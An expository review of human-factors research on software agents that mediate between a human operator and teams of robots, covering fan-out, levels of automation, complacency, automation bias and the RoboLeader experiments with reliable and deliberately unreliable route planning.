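# Software agents between a human operator and a team of robots: what they save and how supervision through them fails

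## Why an agent is placed between the operator and the robots

A mediating agent is software that sits between a team of robots and a human operator, who decides what the team should achieve and is responsible for what it does. The agent turns the operator's goals into plans, passes the plans to the robots and reports back. The operator can accept, change or reject what the agent proposes. The robots might be ground vehicles searching a damaged building for survivors, drones watching the road ahead of a convoy, or a mix of both.

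Such software is meant to make up for a shortage of people. Crandall and Cummings (2007) pointed out in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that most robot teams in service in the 2000s needed several people for each robot. The Predator drone, for example, took a crew of three (Wang, Lewis and Chien, *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*). Researchers, many of them working for the US military, wanted one person to control several robots instead.

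Nobody can steer eight vehicles at once, so the operator of a team has to work by supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machines and stepping in at intervals. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, describe this work using five roles from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The operator plans a course of action, instructs the machines, monitors them, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the outcome. The roles depend on one another, because a badly planned or badly explained mission needs more monitoring and intervention later.

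*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), a report on an agent that plans routes for a team of robots, gives two reasons to keep the operator rather than automate all five. People have goals that no one has programmed into the robots, and events on the ground can force a change of plan. Chen and colleagues expected a person to stay in charge of at least the critical decisions for the foreseeable future.

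### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can keep usefully employed. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed estimating it from two times. Neglect time is how long, on average, a robot can go without attention before its expected performance drops below some threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to serve the robot once, which means grasping its situation, deciding what it should do next and entering the command. Then:

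fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The ratio counts the other robots that the operator can serve while the first one works alone. The 1 is the first robot.

An agent can let one person run more robots by reducing the time each robot takes to serve, but checking the agent's work uses up some of the time saved. Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and takes 20 seconds to serve. One person can then run 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots, a fan-out of 4. If an agent proposes each route, serving a robot takes only 10 seconds and fan-out rises to 7. But the proposals are sometimes wrong, and a careful operator spends 5 seconds checking each one. That raises interaction time to 15 seconds and lowers fan-out to 5, so the agent adds one robot instead of three. If checking took 10 seconds, the agent would save no time.

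An operator who doesn't check at all also scores 7 under the formula. The formula is based only on time and has no term for errors, such as a robot driving down the wrong road, so a careless operator scores higher than a careful one.

Experiments have found that checking automation can add to an operator's workload. Chen and colleagues' review of supervisory control includes a 2002 simulation by Ruff and colleagues, in which participants directed one, two or four drones with the help of automation. When the automation was right 95 percent of the time, participants reported a higher workload if it needed their approval before acting than if it acted unless they objected, because they were double-checking it.

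The basic formula also leaves out other demands on the operator's time. A robot that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another or has lost track and not noticed it. Cummings and colleagues therefore added average waiting time to interaction time in the denominator. In the invented example without the agent, a wait of 10 seconds cuts fan-out from 4 to 3. Switching tasks also takes up time, because people are slower and make more mistakes just after a change. In an experiment reviewed by Chen and colleagues, Squire and colleagues found delays of several seconds in a simulated robot game.

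Average times also don't show when robots need help. If they need it at irregular moments, several will need it at once and then none will. Wang and colleagues cite a result that even moderate variation in neglect time can leave an operator waiting 90 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that each robot does its own separate job. When two robots must push one box together, steering them takes all of an operator's attention, leaving no neglect time to spend on a third.

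Crandall and Cummings compared the formula with what people did. Twelve participants directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions to fetch objects from an unmapped maze. Participants earned a point for each object and lost a point for each robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected grew with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six and eight also left more robots behind than teams of two and four, so the best size was between four and six.

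The basic formula could not find that range reliably. Its prediction rose with the size of the team in which the researchers had measured the times, because neglect time depended on how busy the operator was as well as on how capable the robot was. Operators with two robots had spare time and kept adjusting the routes, which shortened the neglect periods, while operators with eight left each robot alone until it arrived. Adding waiting time made the predictions steadier but too low, and none of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried gave the observed range consistently. Their robots always had their exact positions, which real robots do not, and the researchers did not extend their figures to real machines. The formula is useful for identifying what a designer can change, but it is a poor guide to how many robots to buy.

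Evidence on the ceiling comes mostly from simulated searches. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Wang, Lewis and colleagues reviewed studies of people directing ground robots to find targets. They concluded that fan-out stops rising, so that extra robots add nothing, at between 4 and 9 or more robots, depending on how autonomous the robots are and how demanding the environment is. Chen and colleagues quoted that range when they introduced RoboLeader. In Wang and Lewis's experiment, performance on the full search task improved from four robots to eight and worsened from eight to twelve, while workload rose with each increase.

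Cummings and Guerlain found that participants in a simulation could handle 16 missiles before their performance suffered, presumably because a missile in flight needs little attention until it has to be given a new target. In a much later field experiment reported by IEEE Spectrum, people directed a swarm of ground and aerial vehicles and felt overwhelmed only for brief periods. But Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, who combined an experiment on several operators sharing robots with a computer simulation, found some evidence that operators do better when they work below their maximum capacity.

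### Four jobs for the agent

Agents relieve the operator in different ways, and it helps to separate four jobs, although one system may do several of them.

Route planning is the task most commonly given to the agent. The operator picks a destination or approves a path, and the agent works out the turns. This shortens interaction time. It can also lengthen neglect time, because a robot that meets a blocked road no longer has to stop and wait for the operator.

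An agent can also hold back, rank or queue the robots' alerts to the operator. For instance, *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared a queue that showed one alarm at a time, quickest job first, with a display of every current alarm. The case for such help is fairly strong, because participants in Crandall and Cummings's maze became worse at picking the robot that most needed them as the number of robots grew.

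The agent's third job is to assign robots to tasks. The operator asks for a bridge inspection, and the agent decides which robot goes. Its fourth job is to translate orders into plans. The operator speaks or types an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent converts it into commands the robots can execute, which saves the operator the time of entering them one by one.

The agent's jobs differ in how easily an operator can catch a mistake. A bad route is visible on the map, but when the agent wrongly holds back an alert, nothing on the screen reveals the error. If the agent misreads an order, it may produce a plan that looks sensible but is for the wrong mission.

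Route planning was automated first because navigation limited how many robots a person could control in a search. *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) found this limit and recommended automating navigation while people continued to look for the targets.

An experiment by Wang, Lewis and Chien gives an idea of what operators gain when software plans the robots' paths. Thirty pairs of participants each directed 24 simulated robots for 25 minutes, searching for victims in an office building with obstacles. Half of the pairs plotted the robots' paths by hand. For the other half, the robots planned their own paths and shared them with robots nearby, so the planning software ran within the team and not in a single agent between the team and the operators. Pairs with automatic planning found about 16 victims on average, compared with 12 for pairs who plotted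 by hand. The pairs who plotted by hand had plainly run out of attention, since on average more than four of their 24 robots never received a path.

The gain came entirely from covering more ground, since the two groups found victims at about the same rate per square metre searched. Participants with automatic planning more often left victims unmarked when they appeared on camera, about 70 instances per pair against 43. They also took longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot, 31 seconds against 19. Victims pass out of view more often when robots rarely stop, which may explain some of the misses. The slower marking seems to have come from having to work out where a robot was and what its camera was showing, because the participants had not sent it there. However, they placed their marks on the map more accurately. On this evidence automatic planning was worth having, but the attention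 it freed did not simply go to the search.

### What the operator can lose

Workload is the demand a task makes on the operator. Most experiments measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their own effort, frustration and performance. A low score may mean that the agent took over some tedious work, or that the operator stopped doing part of the job.

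To tell these apart, researchers also measure situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley divided into three levels. At level 1, the operator perceives what is there, such as that robot 3 has stopped. At level 2, the operator understands the situation, in this case that rubble is blocking the corridor. At level 3, the operator projects what will happen next, here that nobody will search the north wing before the batteries run out unless another robot goes round by the stairs. Each level depends on the one before, so an operator who has not noticed that robot 3 has stopped cannot foresee that the north wing will go unsearched.

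Aviation research suggests that even the first level fails easily, including for trained pilots who each have a single aircraft to think about. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, pilots noticed only about 30 percent of the changes that should have made them revise their flight plans. In another, they detected 1 of 32 unexpected changes in the mode of an automated aid.

How much awareness the operator needs depends on what the agent may do without asking. Parasuraman and colleagues (2000) set out ten levels of automation, or levels of autonomy, for decisions and actions:

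| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the operator only on request |
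| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

At level 5, which researchers call management by consent, the operator must approve a plan before it goes ahead. At level 6, management by exception, the plan goes ahead unless the operator objects, even if the operator is looking elsewhere. Airline pilots whom Olson and Sarter surveyed preferred consent in normal conditions and exception under time pressure and heavy workload, when they would have the least time to object. Requiring consent does not guarantee scrutiny either. When the same researchers put pilots under time pressure in a simulator, the pilots often approved plans without noticing conflicts in them.

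As the level of automation rises, the operator goes from acting to watching and loses the knowledge needed to step back in, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a report on two experiments with a simulated convoy, cites an earlier finding by Endsley and Kiris that intermediate automation only partly prevents this. Operators maintained their perception of what was happening (level 1 situation awareness) but not their understanding of it (level 2). Intermediate automation is therefore not a full solution, because an operator needs that understanding to judge whether a plan is good.

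An operator is complacent when they monitor the agent or the robots less than the agent's reliability (the share of cases in which it is right) warrants. Complacency is hard to identify from behaviour alone because checking a very reliable agent less often is reasonable up to a point. Wright and colleagues list the conditions that encourage it: inexperience, high workload, a system that has been consistently right, and several tasks competing for attention. An operator with a large robot team and a good agent may face nearly all of these conditions.

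Automation bias is following the agent's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong. Manzey and colleagues (2008) gave people an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated control task. The aid improved their performance overall, but about half of them followed it when its diagnosis was wrong. Participants who had worked at the highest level of automation also did worse when they had to return to manual control.

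Operators can err in the other direction as well. Over-reliance means accepting the agent's wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting its right advice. In principle the rule for avoiding both is simple, and Chen and colleagues write it as an inequality. The operator should intervene only if

P(operator's decision is correct) > P(agent's decision is correct)

In practice people estimate their own accuracy badly, and small details of procedure can lead them to rely too much on either themselves or the automation. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues with an automated target detector, participants who decided before seeing its answer tended to stick to their own judgement even when the detector's was better. Participants who saw the answer together with the scene tended to rely on it too much. One explanation is that both groups were saving effort, the first by not reconsidering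 their decision and the second by not forming their own.

### Early agents and the problem of distance

Designers were building software assistants for robot operators by the late 1990s. Murphy and Rogers (1998), in *Intelligent assistance for human supervisory control of multiple robots*, reported progress on an agent that helped a person diagnose faults in remote ground robots and work out how to recover from them. The agent was to gather views of the failed robot from any available source, such as nearby robots, a building's security cameras or a satellite. It was meant to give the operator a fuller picture of the failure, not to remove the need to look.

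Later designs put more of the coordination into software. In *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, Wang, Lewis and Scerri proposed having robots cooperate to reduce the operator's burden of shifting attention between them. Stubbs and colleagues (2008), at Carnegie Mellon University, tested a "robot proxy" that helped people plan an exploration task and supervised less capable robots on their behalf. People with the proxy planned more accurately, finished faster and better understood what the robots could do. An intermediary can therefore save time without reducing the operator's understanding. However, this proxy was built to create common ground between the person and the robots, and an agent built only to save time may not have the same effect.

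By 2014, researchers had moved from asking whether agents could help to asking how agents affected the people using them. In their review of the field, *Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control*, Chen and Barnes (2014) identified trust and situation awareness as the two key human performance issues and considered how people could keep the authority to decide.

Wright and colleagues wrote that an agent can be a "boon" to an operator with many tasks, but that it also creates a distance that makes the robot team harder to supervise. The operator deals with the agent and the agent deals with the robots, so what the operator knows about the robots increasingly comes from the same agent whose advice the operator has to judge. The researchers added that the result is often automation bias in the agent's favour, but left the cause open. Operators might go along with the agent because they realise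 they know too little to overrule it, or because they have fallen out of the loop and no longer notice that there is anything to overrule. Operators who realise they know too little need more information about the routes and the robots, but that alone probably wouldn't do much for those who are out of the loop.

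## RoboLeader: one agent that plans routes for a team of robots

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida built RoboLeader to plan routes for a team of ground robots. Chen and colleagues wanted the operator to deal only with RoboLeader, to leave more attention for other work. In *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management*, the laboratory's researchers later described this arrangement, in which one person controls several vehicles through a single agent, as the first of their design patterns.

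The researchers tested RoboLeader in a search of a town, the pursuit of a truck and a convoy, and published the results between 2010 and 2013. Each time they recruited about 30 people from the Orlando area, trained them for about an hour and used the same simulator. The results therefore describe beginners directing simulated robots for an hour or two, and experienced soldiers with real robots might behave differently.

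### How the agent changes a route

Before a search begins, each robot has a planned route through a grid of streets. RoboLeader revises a route when it leads through a blocked or hostile area, when another place suddenly needs urgent attention, or when a robot breaks down. The procedure that Chen and colleagues describe has five steps:

1. The event puts a tag on the data record of the affected robot.
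2. A control loop, which is a piece of code that watches for one type of tag, finds the robot and picks a start point and an end point for a new stretch of route.
3. A path generator finds a way through the streets from the start point to the end point.
4. The control loop joins the new stretch to the parts of the old route that are still usable.
5. The operator sees the revised route on the screen and accepts or changes it.

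The points chosen in step 2 depend on the event. For a roadblock, the control loop puts the start point on one side of the blocked area and the end point on the other. The detour stays close to the blocked area, so the robot soon returns to its old route and still searches most of its assigned streets.

For an urgent location, the control loop selects which robots to divert and runs the path generator twice, first to plan a path from a robot's current position to that location and then to plan one from there to its original destination. When a robot breaks down, the new path runs from where it broke down to its original destination, for a recovery team to use.

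The path generator lists the street crossings that the robot can reach next, measures the straight-line distance from each to the end point, and moves to the closest one. It repeats this until it reaches the end point.

The rule Chen and colleagues describe chooses the next crossing using only its straight-line distance to the destination, so the generator's routes need not be the shortest. If a robot is equally far from crossing A, which is 200 metres from the destination in a straight line, and crossing B, which is 260 metres from it, the generator picks A. But if the street beyond A bends away and takes 500 metres to reach the destination, while the street from B runs straight there, the route through A is longer. The generator is based on A* ("A-star"), a standard method for finding short routes, but A* normally also counts the distance already travelled.

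An operator can see on the map whether a proposed route avoids the roadblock, but can only tell that a shorter route exists by doing some of the planning that the agent was supposed to take over.

RoboLeader also needs complete information about the state of every vehicle and about every event the robots have detected. The simulator supplied this information, and none of the three experiments tested what happens when a robot reports the wrong position or loses its radio link.

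Because the operator has to approve each new route, RoboLeader's route planning belongs at level 5 on the scale of automation, management by consent.

### A faster search

In the first experiment, 30 participants searched a simulated town for ten armed insurgents and ten improvised explosive devices. Each participant searched once with four robots and once with eight. One group had RoboLeader, and the other did all its replanning by hand. The robots could not recognise targets, so both groups had to look for them in the robots' video, which also showed civilians and friendly soldiers.

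Each scenario included six events that called for a new route. Three were obstacles that a robot ran into, and three were new intelligence reports. Participants without RoboLeader had to notice the event and work out a new route, while those with it received a proposed route.

Missions took 20.68 minutes on average with RoboLeader and 23.77 minutes without it, a saving of about 13 percent, or roughly half a minute for each of the six events. Quicker replanning may not account for all of the saving, because RoboLeader also proposed sending robots that finished early to streets the team had not yet searched, if this would shorten the mission. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much time each kind of help saved.

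The agent made no significant difference to anything in this table, while the number of robots made a significant difference to every row:

| Average score | 4 robots, no agent | 4 robots, RoboLeader | 8 robots, no agent | 8 robots, RoboLeader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 6.67 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 5.53 |
| Explosive devices found (of 10) | 8.33 | 8.40 | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| Situation awareness (5 questions) | 2.32 | 2.43 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
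| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.38 | 61.27 | 71.40 | 67.11 |

Participants with eight robots had twice as many cameras and found fewer targets. RoboLeader did much of the route planning, but participants still had to watch all the video themselves. The agent therefore shortened the mission but did not enable one person to search well with a larger team.

Averaged over both team sizes, workload was 64.11 with RoboLeader and 69.38 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the agent had no effect on workload. Because individual ratings had standard deviations of about 15 to 18 points, a true difference of 5 points would usually not reach significance with 30 people split into two groups.

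Chen and colleagues concluded that the out-of-the-loop problem had not appeared, because awareness was no lower with RoboLeader. To measure awareness, they blanked the screen five times per scenario and asked questions such as where the robots were, which areas they had searched and which robot had met the most insurgents. Most of these questions test what the operator has perceived and remembered (level 1 awareness) and barely test the operator's understanding of the situation (level 2).

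### Fewer looks at the video

The screen showed each robot's video as a thumbnail, and participants clicked a thumbnail to enlarge it and look for targets. Participants with RoboLeader clicked significantly less often than those without it, which Chen and colleagues called complacency. The gap was wider with eight robots than with four.

A good argument supports their reading. RoboLeader planned routes and did nothing to find targets, so its users had just as much reason to search the video as the other group. If they searched less because RoboLeader was planning the routes, they were relying on it for something it could not do.

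But the participants who clicked less found about as many targets as the other group, and the correlation between a participant's clicks and targets found was not significant. The experiment therefore gave no sign of harm, though it does not rule out complacency, because an operator can be complacent without performing worse in a particular session.

The two groups also had different amounts of time to click. Chen and colleagues compared the number of clicks and described no adjustment for mission length. Someone who clicks 100 times in 23.77 minutes would, at the same rate, click 87 times in 20.68 minutes. Shorter missions would therefore produce part of the gap even if both groups watched the video equally closely, so clicks per minute would have been a better measure.

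Participants without RoboLeader may also have had more reasons to open the video. They had to notice for themselves when an event disrupted a route, and some of their clicks may have been checks on a robot's progress. An agent that reports the problem and proposes a detour makes such checks less necessary.

A direct test of complacency would include some bad routes and count how many of them operators approve. Chen and colleagues don't describe including any in this experiment, though they deliberately made RoboLeader's advice unreliable in a separate one, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. They wrote that the difference in clicks needed further investigation, which is safer than concluding that operators were complacent.

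### Chasing a truck

For the pursuit experiment, Chen and colleagues extended RoboLeader so that it could decide where each robot should go as well as how to get there. Participants used four ground robots to corner a truck driving through a town at about 3 miles per hour. A drone overhead tracked the truck, and the truck's position appeared on the map. Participants also had to find armed insurgents in the video from the ground robots.

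RoboLeader first identifies the street crossings from which a robot could approach the truck. In the researchers' example, three crossings are on the truck's escape routes and a fourth is behind it. The agent calculates the length of a path from every robot to every crossing, which makes 16 paths for four robots. It sends the robot with the shortest path to the crossing at the end of that path, then assigns the next closest robot in the same way until every robot has a destination. It fills the escape routes first, and any robot left over follows the truck. The agent repeats the calculation at a fixed rate as the truck moves.

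Assigning the closest robot first is quick to compute but does not always close the exits soonest. Suppose robot A is 100 metres from the north exit and 120 from the east exit, while robot B is 150 metres from the north exit and 400 from the east. The rule sends A north because that is the shortest path, so B must drive 400 metres to the east exit. If A went east and B went north, neither would drive more than 150 metres.

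Twenty-eight people took part, and each worked under four conditions for about 20 minutes apiece:

- **Manual:** the participant plotted every robot's path and adjusted it as the truck moved.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the participant picked a destination for each robot, and RoboLeader planned the path.
- **Semi-autonomous with visualisation:** RoboLeader gave the same help, and a display rated how well the robots were closing in.
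- **Fully automated:** RoboLeader proposed the destinations and the paths, and the participant could accept, change or reject them.

The fully automated condition was therefore less automatic than its name suggests, because the operator could still turn down any plan.

The display used two measures. One gave each robot a score for its direction:

direction score = 100% × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the robot's heading and a straight line to the truck. A robot driving straight at the truck scores 100 percent, one driving at right angles to that line scores 0, and one driving directly away scores −100 percent. The other measure was the number of the truck's escape routes that had a robot assigned.

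In the manual condition, 63 percent of participants cornered the truck, compared with 96 percent in the semi-autonomous condition without the display, 86 percent in the semi-autonomous condition with it, and 86 percent in the fully automated condition. *Effectiveness Of Roboleader For Dynamic Re-Tasking In An Urban Environment* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2011), a conference paper on the experiment, reports 63 percent without RoboLeader and 89 percent with it. The 89 percent is the average of the three assisted conditions, not the success rate of full automation.

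The same summary says that full automation was more effective than partial assistance. That claim comes from another measure, the encapsulation score, on which the fully automated condition did significantly better than the other three. RoboLeader calculated this score with its own algorithm, so when participants accepted its proposals, it was in effect scoring plans it had made by similar rules. This probably favoured full automation.

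The success rates of the three assisted conditions are too close to rank. With 28 participants, the difference between 96 and 86 percent is about three people. The evidence is stronger that participants did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none. The display had little effect, and Chen and colleagues thought the map already showed participants what they needed.

As in the town search, RoboLeader did not help participants with their other task, finding insurgents. They found between 61 and 64 percent of the insurgents in every condition, and their awareness did not differ either. Workload did not differ significantly across the four conditions, but when the researchers combined the three assisted conditions, it was significantly lower with RoboLeader (58.36) than without it (63.87).

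The researchers pointed out that the slow truck made the pursuit fairly easy. They suggested that RoboLeader might be more useful against a faster truck.

### More autonomy in a convoy

Unlike these two experiments, the convoy experiment showed that operators used the time or attention they saved to find more targets. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 participants each acted as a vehicle commander supervising a convoy made up of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. They had to keep the three at set distances from one another, change the route when a hazard or an intelligence report required it, and watch the cameras for armed people and vehicles on all sides.

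Every participant worked under three conditions. In the manual condition, they did everything themselves. In the semi-autonomous condition, RoboLeader kept the vehicles properly spaced without asking the participant. In the fully autonomous condition, it also proposed new routes, which they could accept or reject.

| Average result | Manual | Spacing only | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby targets detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
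| False alarms per mission | 2.43 | 3.23 | 2.40 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.09 | 55.24 | 47.49 |

Workload fell significantly with each increase in autonomy. Detection improved significantly when RoboLeader took over the spacing, but did not improve further when it also proposed routes. No condition offered route planning alone, so these results can't show whether spacing help is more useful than route planning.

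Eye tracking suggests that operators' attention moved from the map to the camera views when RoboLeader handled the spacing. The share of the mission they spent looking at the map fell from 37 percent in the manual condition to 19 percent with RoboLeader. The share spent looking at the centre of the forward camera view rose from 26 to 36 percent, and the share spent on the unmanned ground vehicle's camera rose from 5 to 9 percent.

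Here participants used the attention RoboLeader freed to watch the cameras, probably because the agent had taken over a continuous task. Without it, they had to monitor the spacing throughout the mission, and pause and restart vehicles whenever the distances drifted. In the town search, RoboLeader helped mainly at six moments in each scenario.

Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.43), although Wright and colleagues wrote in their discussion that RoboLeader improved it. They also wrote that participants raised significantly more false alarms (mistaken sightings of armed people) in the semi-autonomous condition, but the overall comparison had narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079). They suggested that participants had trusted the agent too much, which is an odd explanation because RoboLeader did not identify targets.

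It is also unclear why participants rated their workload lowest in the fully autonomous condition. The rating was almost 8 points lower than in the semi-autonomous condition, but how often participants fixed their eyes on something, their blink rate and the length of their eye movements did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues thought the lower rating might reflect boredom more than relief. If so, adding route proposals made participants less engaged without helping them find more targets.

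Participants generally found RoboLeader easy to use and trusted its information. Their ratings averaged about 125 on a questionnaire scored from 22 to 154. Participants who rated it highly did not detect more targets than those who rated it lower.

Several other publications appear to report this experiment, including Chen, Quinn and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments*, and Wright, Chen and Barnes (2018), in *Human-automation interaction for multiple robot control*. Their agreement with the 2013 report should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

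### Which operators gained

In all three experiments, the researchers examined whether some people benefited more from the agent than others. They measured spatial ability, the skill of picturing objects and directions in one's head, with two tests. In the cube test, participants judged whether two cubes drawn from different angles were the same. The orientation test measured how quickly and accurately participants could work out compass directions from an imagined viewpoint.

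In the town search, participants with higher spatial ability found more insurgents and more explosive devices. RoboLeader did not close this gap. RoboLeader helped those with higher ability slightly more when they were looking for explosive devices, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). In the pursuit, spatial ability had no effect on whether participants cornered the truck.

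The trend in the convoy experiment was the opposite of that in the town search. Without RoboLeader, participants who did well on the orientation test answered 84 percent of the awareness questions correctly, and those who did badly answered 57 percent correctly. With RoboLeader, the weaker group improved to nearly the level of the stronger group, whose scores did not rise. *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013), which also appears to draw on this experiment, described the same trend.

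The weaker group detected more targets with each increase in autonomy. The stronger group detected the most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and dropped to about the weaker group's level when RoboLeader also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues inferred that high autonomy may disengage skilled operators.

This finding would be important if it held up, because it would mean that an agent can make good operators worse, but the evidence so far is weak. Each group had only 15 people, and the pattern appeared with the orientation test but not the cube test. The researchers also tested several personal traits against several outcomes, which makes it more likely that some differences would look significant by chance. On the awareness questions, the stronger group also had less room to improve.

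Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and switch to another when needed. Participants rated their own attentional control on a questionnaire. Those with higher ratings reported lower workload in the town search but not in the convoy experiment.

Wright and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people with high attentional control had benefited from more autonomy, while those with low attentional control had struggled at every level of autonomy. They relied mainly on pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. With more autonomy, pupils became smaller in the high group and stayed about the same in the low group. But this difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11), and the workload ratings showed no such difference.

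Experience with video games had more consistent effects. In the manual condition of the pursuit, 70 percent of frequent players cornered the truck, compared with 43 percent of infrequent players. The infrequent group seems to have had only seven members, so 43 percent would be three people. Frequent players also had better awareness in the pursuit, and frequent players of action games had better awareness in the convoy experiment. The action-game players looked more often at the camera feeds from the drone and the unmanned ground vehicle, which may have helped them keep track of the mission. Frequent players might have less of an advantage outside a simulator, since a simulator is much like a video game.

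Differences between people could be larger than any effect of the agent. In the town search, women's workload ratings averaged about 76 and men's about 60, a gap three times the difference between the groups with and without RoboLeader. With so few participants, a slightly uneven mix of men and women in the two groups could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of the agent on workload.

Wright and colleagues proposed that an agent's level of autonomy should depend on the operator's skill as well as the task's difficulty. To build such an agent, a designer would need a test that predicts who will benefit from more autonomy. The spatial and attention tests did not predict this consistently across these experiments.

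## Agents that decide which alerts reach the operator

In the town search, RoboLeader proposed a new route for every event that required one, so participants never had to look for events it had missed. Agents outside the laboratory will miss some problems and raise false alarms. Both errors matter more when the agent filters alerts, because the operator then watches the alerts instead of the robots and may never see problems the agent doesn't report.

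### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an alert about a problem that does not exist, and a miss is a real problem that the agent does not report. Chen and Barnes reviewed research on both errors in a 2012 journal article, reprinted in the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). They start from Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance, which is leaving the automation to its work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance.

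In a study of drone control, Dixon and Wickens (2006) found that frequent false alarms hurt the task the automation was supposed to help with, because operators responded less to its alerts. Frequent misses did more harm to the operators' other tasks, because operators kept checking for things the automation had missed. In a later study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, false alarms were worse than misses for the automated task and at least as bad for the other tasks.

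Operators can make up for problems the agent misses only if they expect it to miss some. An operator who has never caught the agent missing a problem will probably take a lack of alerts to mean that all is well, and stop checking the robots. False alarms are easier to discover because the operator finds each one by checking the alert.

### What a reliability figure hides

An agent can be highly reliable overall and still raise many false alerts or miss much of what matters. In an invented example of the first problem, an agent checks 100 stretches of route, 10 of which are blocked. It flags 9 of the 10 blocked stretches and 9 of the 90 clear ones. It is right about 90 stretches, so its designer can fairly call it 90 percent reliable, but half of the 18 alerts the operator receives are false.

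The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (p × h) ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of stretches that are blocked, h is the share of blocked stretches that the agent flags, and f is the share of clear stretches that it flags. In the example, p is 0.1, h is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the share of alerts that are real is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or one half. If only 1 stretch in 100 were blocked, about 1 alert in 12 from the same agent would be real.

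The agent sends no alert for the other 82 stretches, one of which is blocked. To find it, the operator might have to check all 82, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Skipping those checks makes sense if an obstacle delays the robot by a few minutes, but not if it could destroy the robot.

A designer can trade one error for the other by changing how much evidence the agent needs before it raises an alert. The numbers in this table are also invented:

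| Evidence needed | Blocked stretches flagged (of 10) | Clear stretches flagged (of 90) | Share of alerts that are real | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10 | 30 | 25% | 70% |
| Moderate | 9 | 9 | 50% | 90% |
| Much | 6 | 2 | 75% | 94% |

The agent that needs the most evidence before raising an alert has the highest overall reliability, but it misses four out of ten obstacles. An agent that never raised an alert would still be 90 percent reliable. An operator therefore can't use overall reliability to decide whether to be more suspicious of an alert or of the absence of one.

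According to Chen and Barnes, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier studies and estimated that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than no automation. This well-known rule of thumb is of limited use because two agents that are both more than 70 percent reliable can still fail in very different ways.

### RoboLeader with deliberate errors

Chen, Barnes and Kenny tested RoboLeader with each kind of error in an experiment they first reported in 2011 in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*. Forty people, ten in each of four groups, directed four robots in a search for ten armed insurgents. They also reset gauges that drifted out of range and answered a question every 30 seconds. Everyone carried out two missions of about half an hour. One took place among about 600 civilians, and the other added about 600 friendly soldiers, whose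 weapons made the insurgents harder to pick out.

For two of the groups, RoboLeader was prone to false alarms. Each of their missions had five events that called for a new route, and RoboLeader proposed a route for all five. It also proposed four unnecessary routes at 60 percent reliability and one at 90 percent. For the remaining groups, RoboLeader was prone to misses. Each of their missions had ten such events, and RoboLeader proposed routes for only two at 60 percent reliability and eight at 90 percent.

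The reliability percentages given for the miss-prone agent match its results only if ten occasions when it was rightly silent count as correct responses. At the lower level, the agent planned two of its ten routes and left the other eight to the operator, but counting the ten silences gives it 12 correct responses out of 20, or 60 percent.

These averages combine both reliability levels and both kinds of mission:

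| Average score | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Routes edited | 96.7% | 71.0% |
| Insurgents found | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 20.0% | 34.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Participants with the miss-prone agent edited fewer routes and found fewer insurgents, but they knew more about where the robots were and what they had searched. Even the better-informed groups answered only about a third of the questions correctly. Chen and Barnes inferred that participants with the miss-prone agent had scanned the map for events RoboLeader might have missed and so watched the video less, but they had no eye-tracking data to confirm this.

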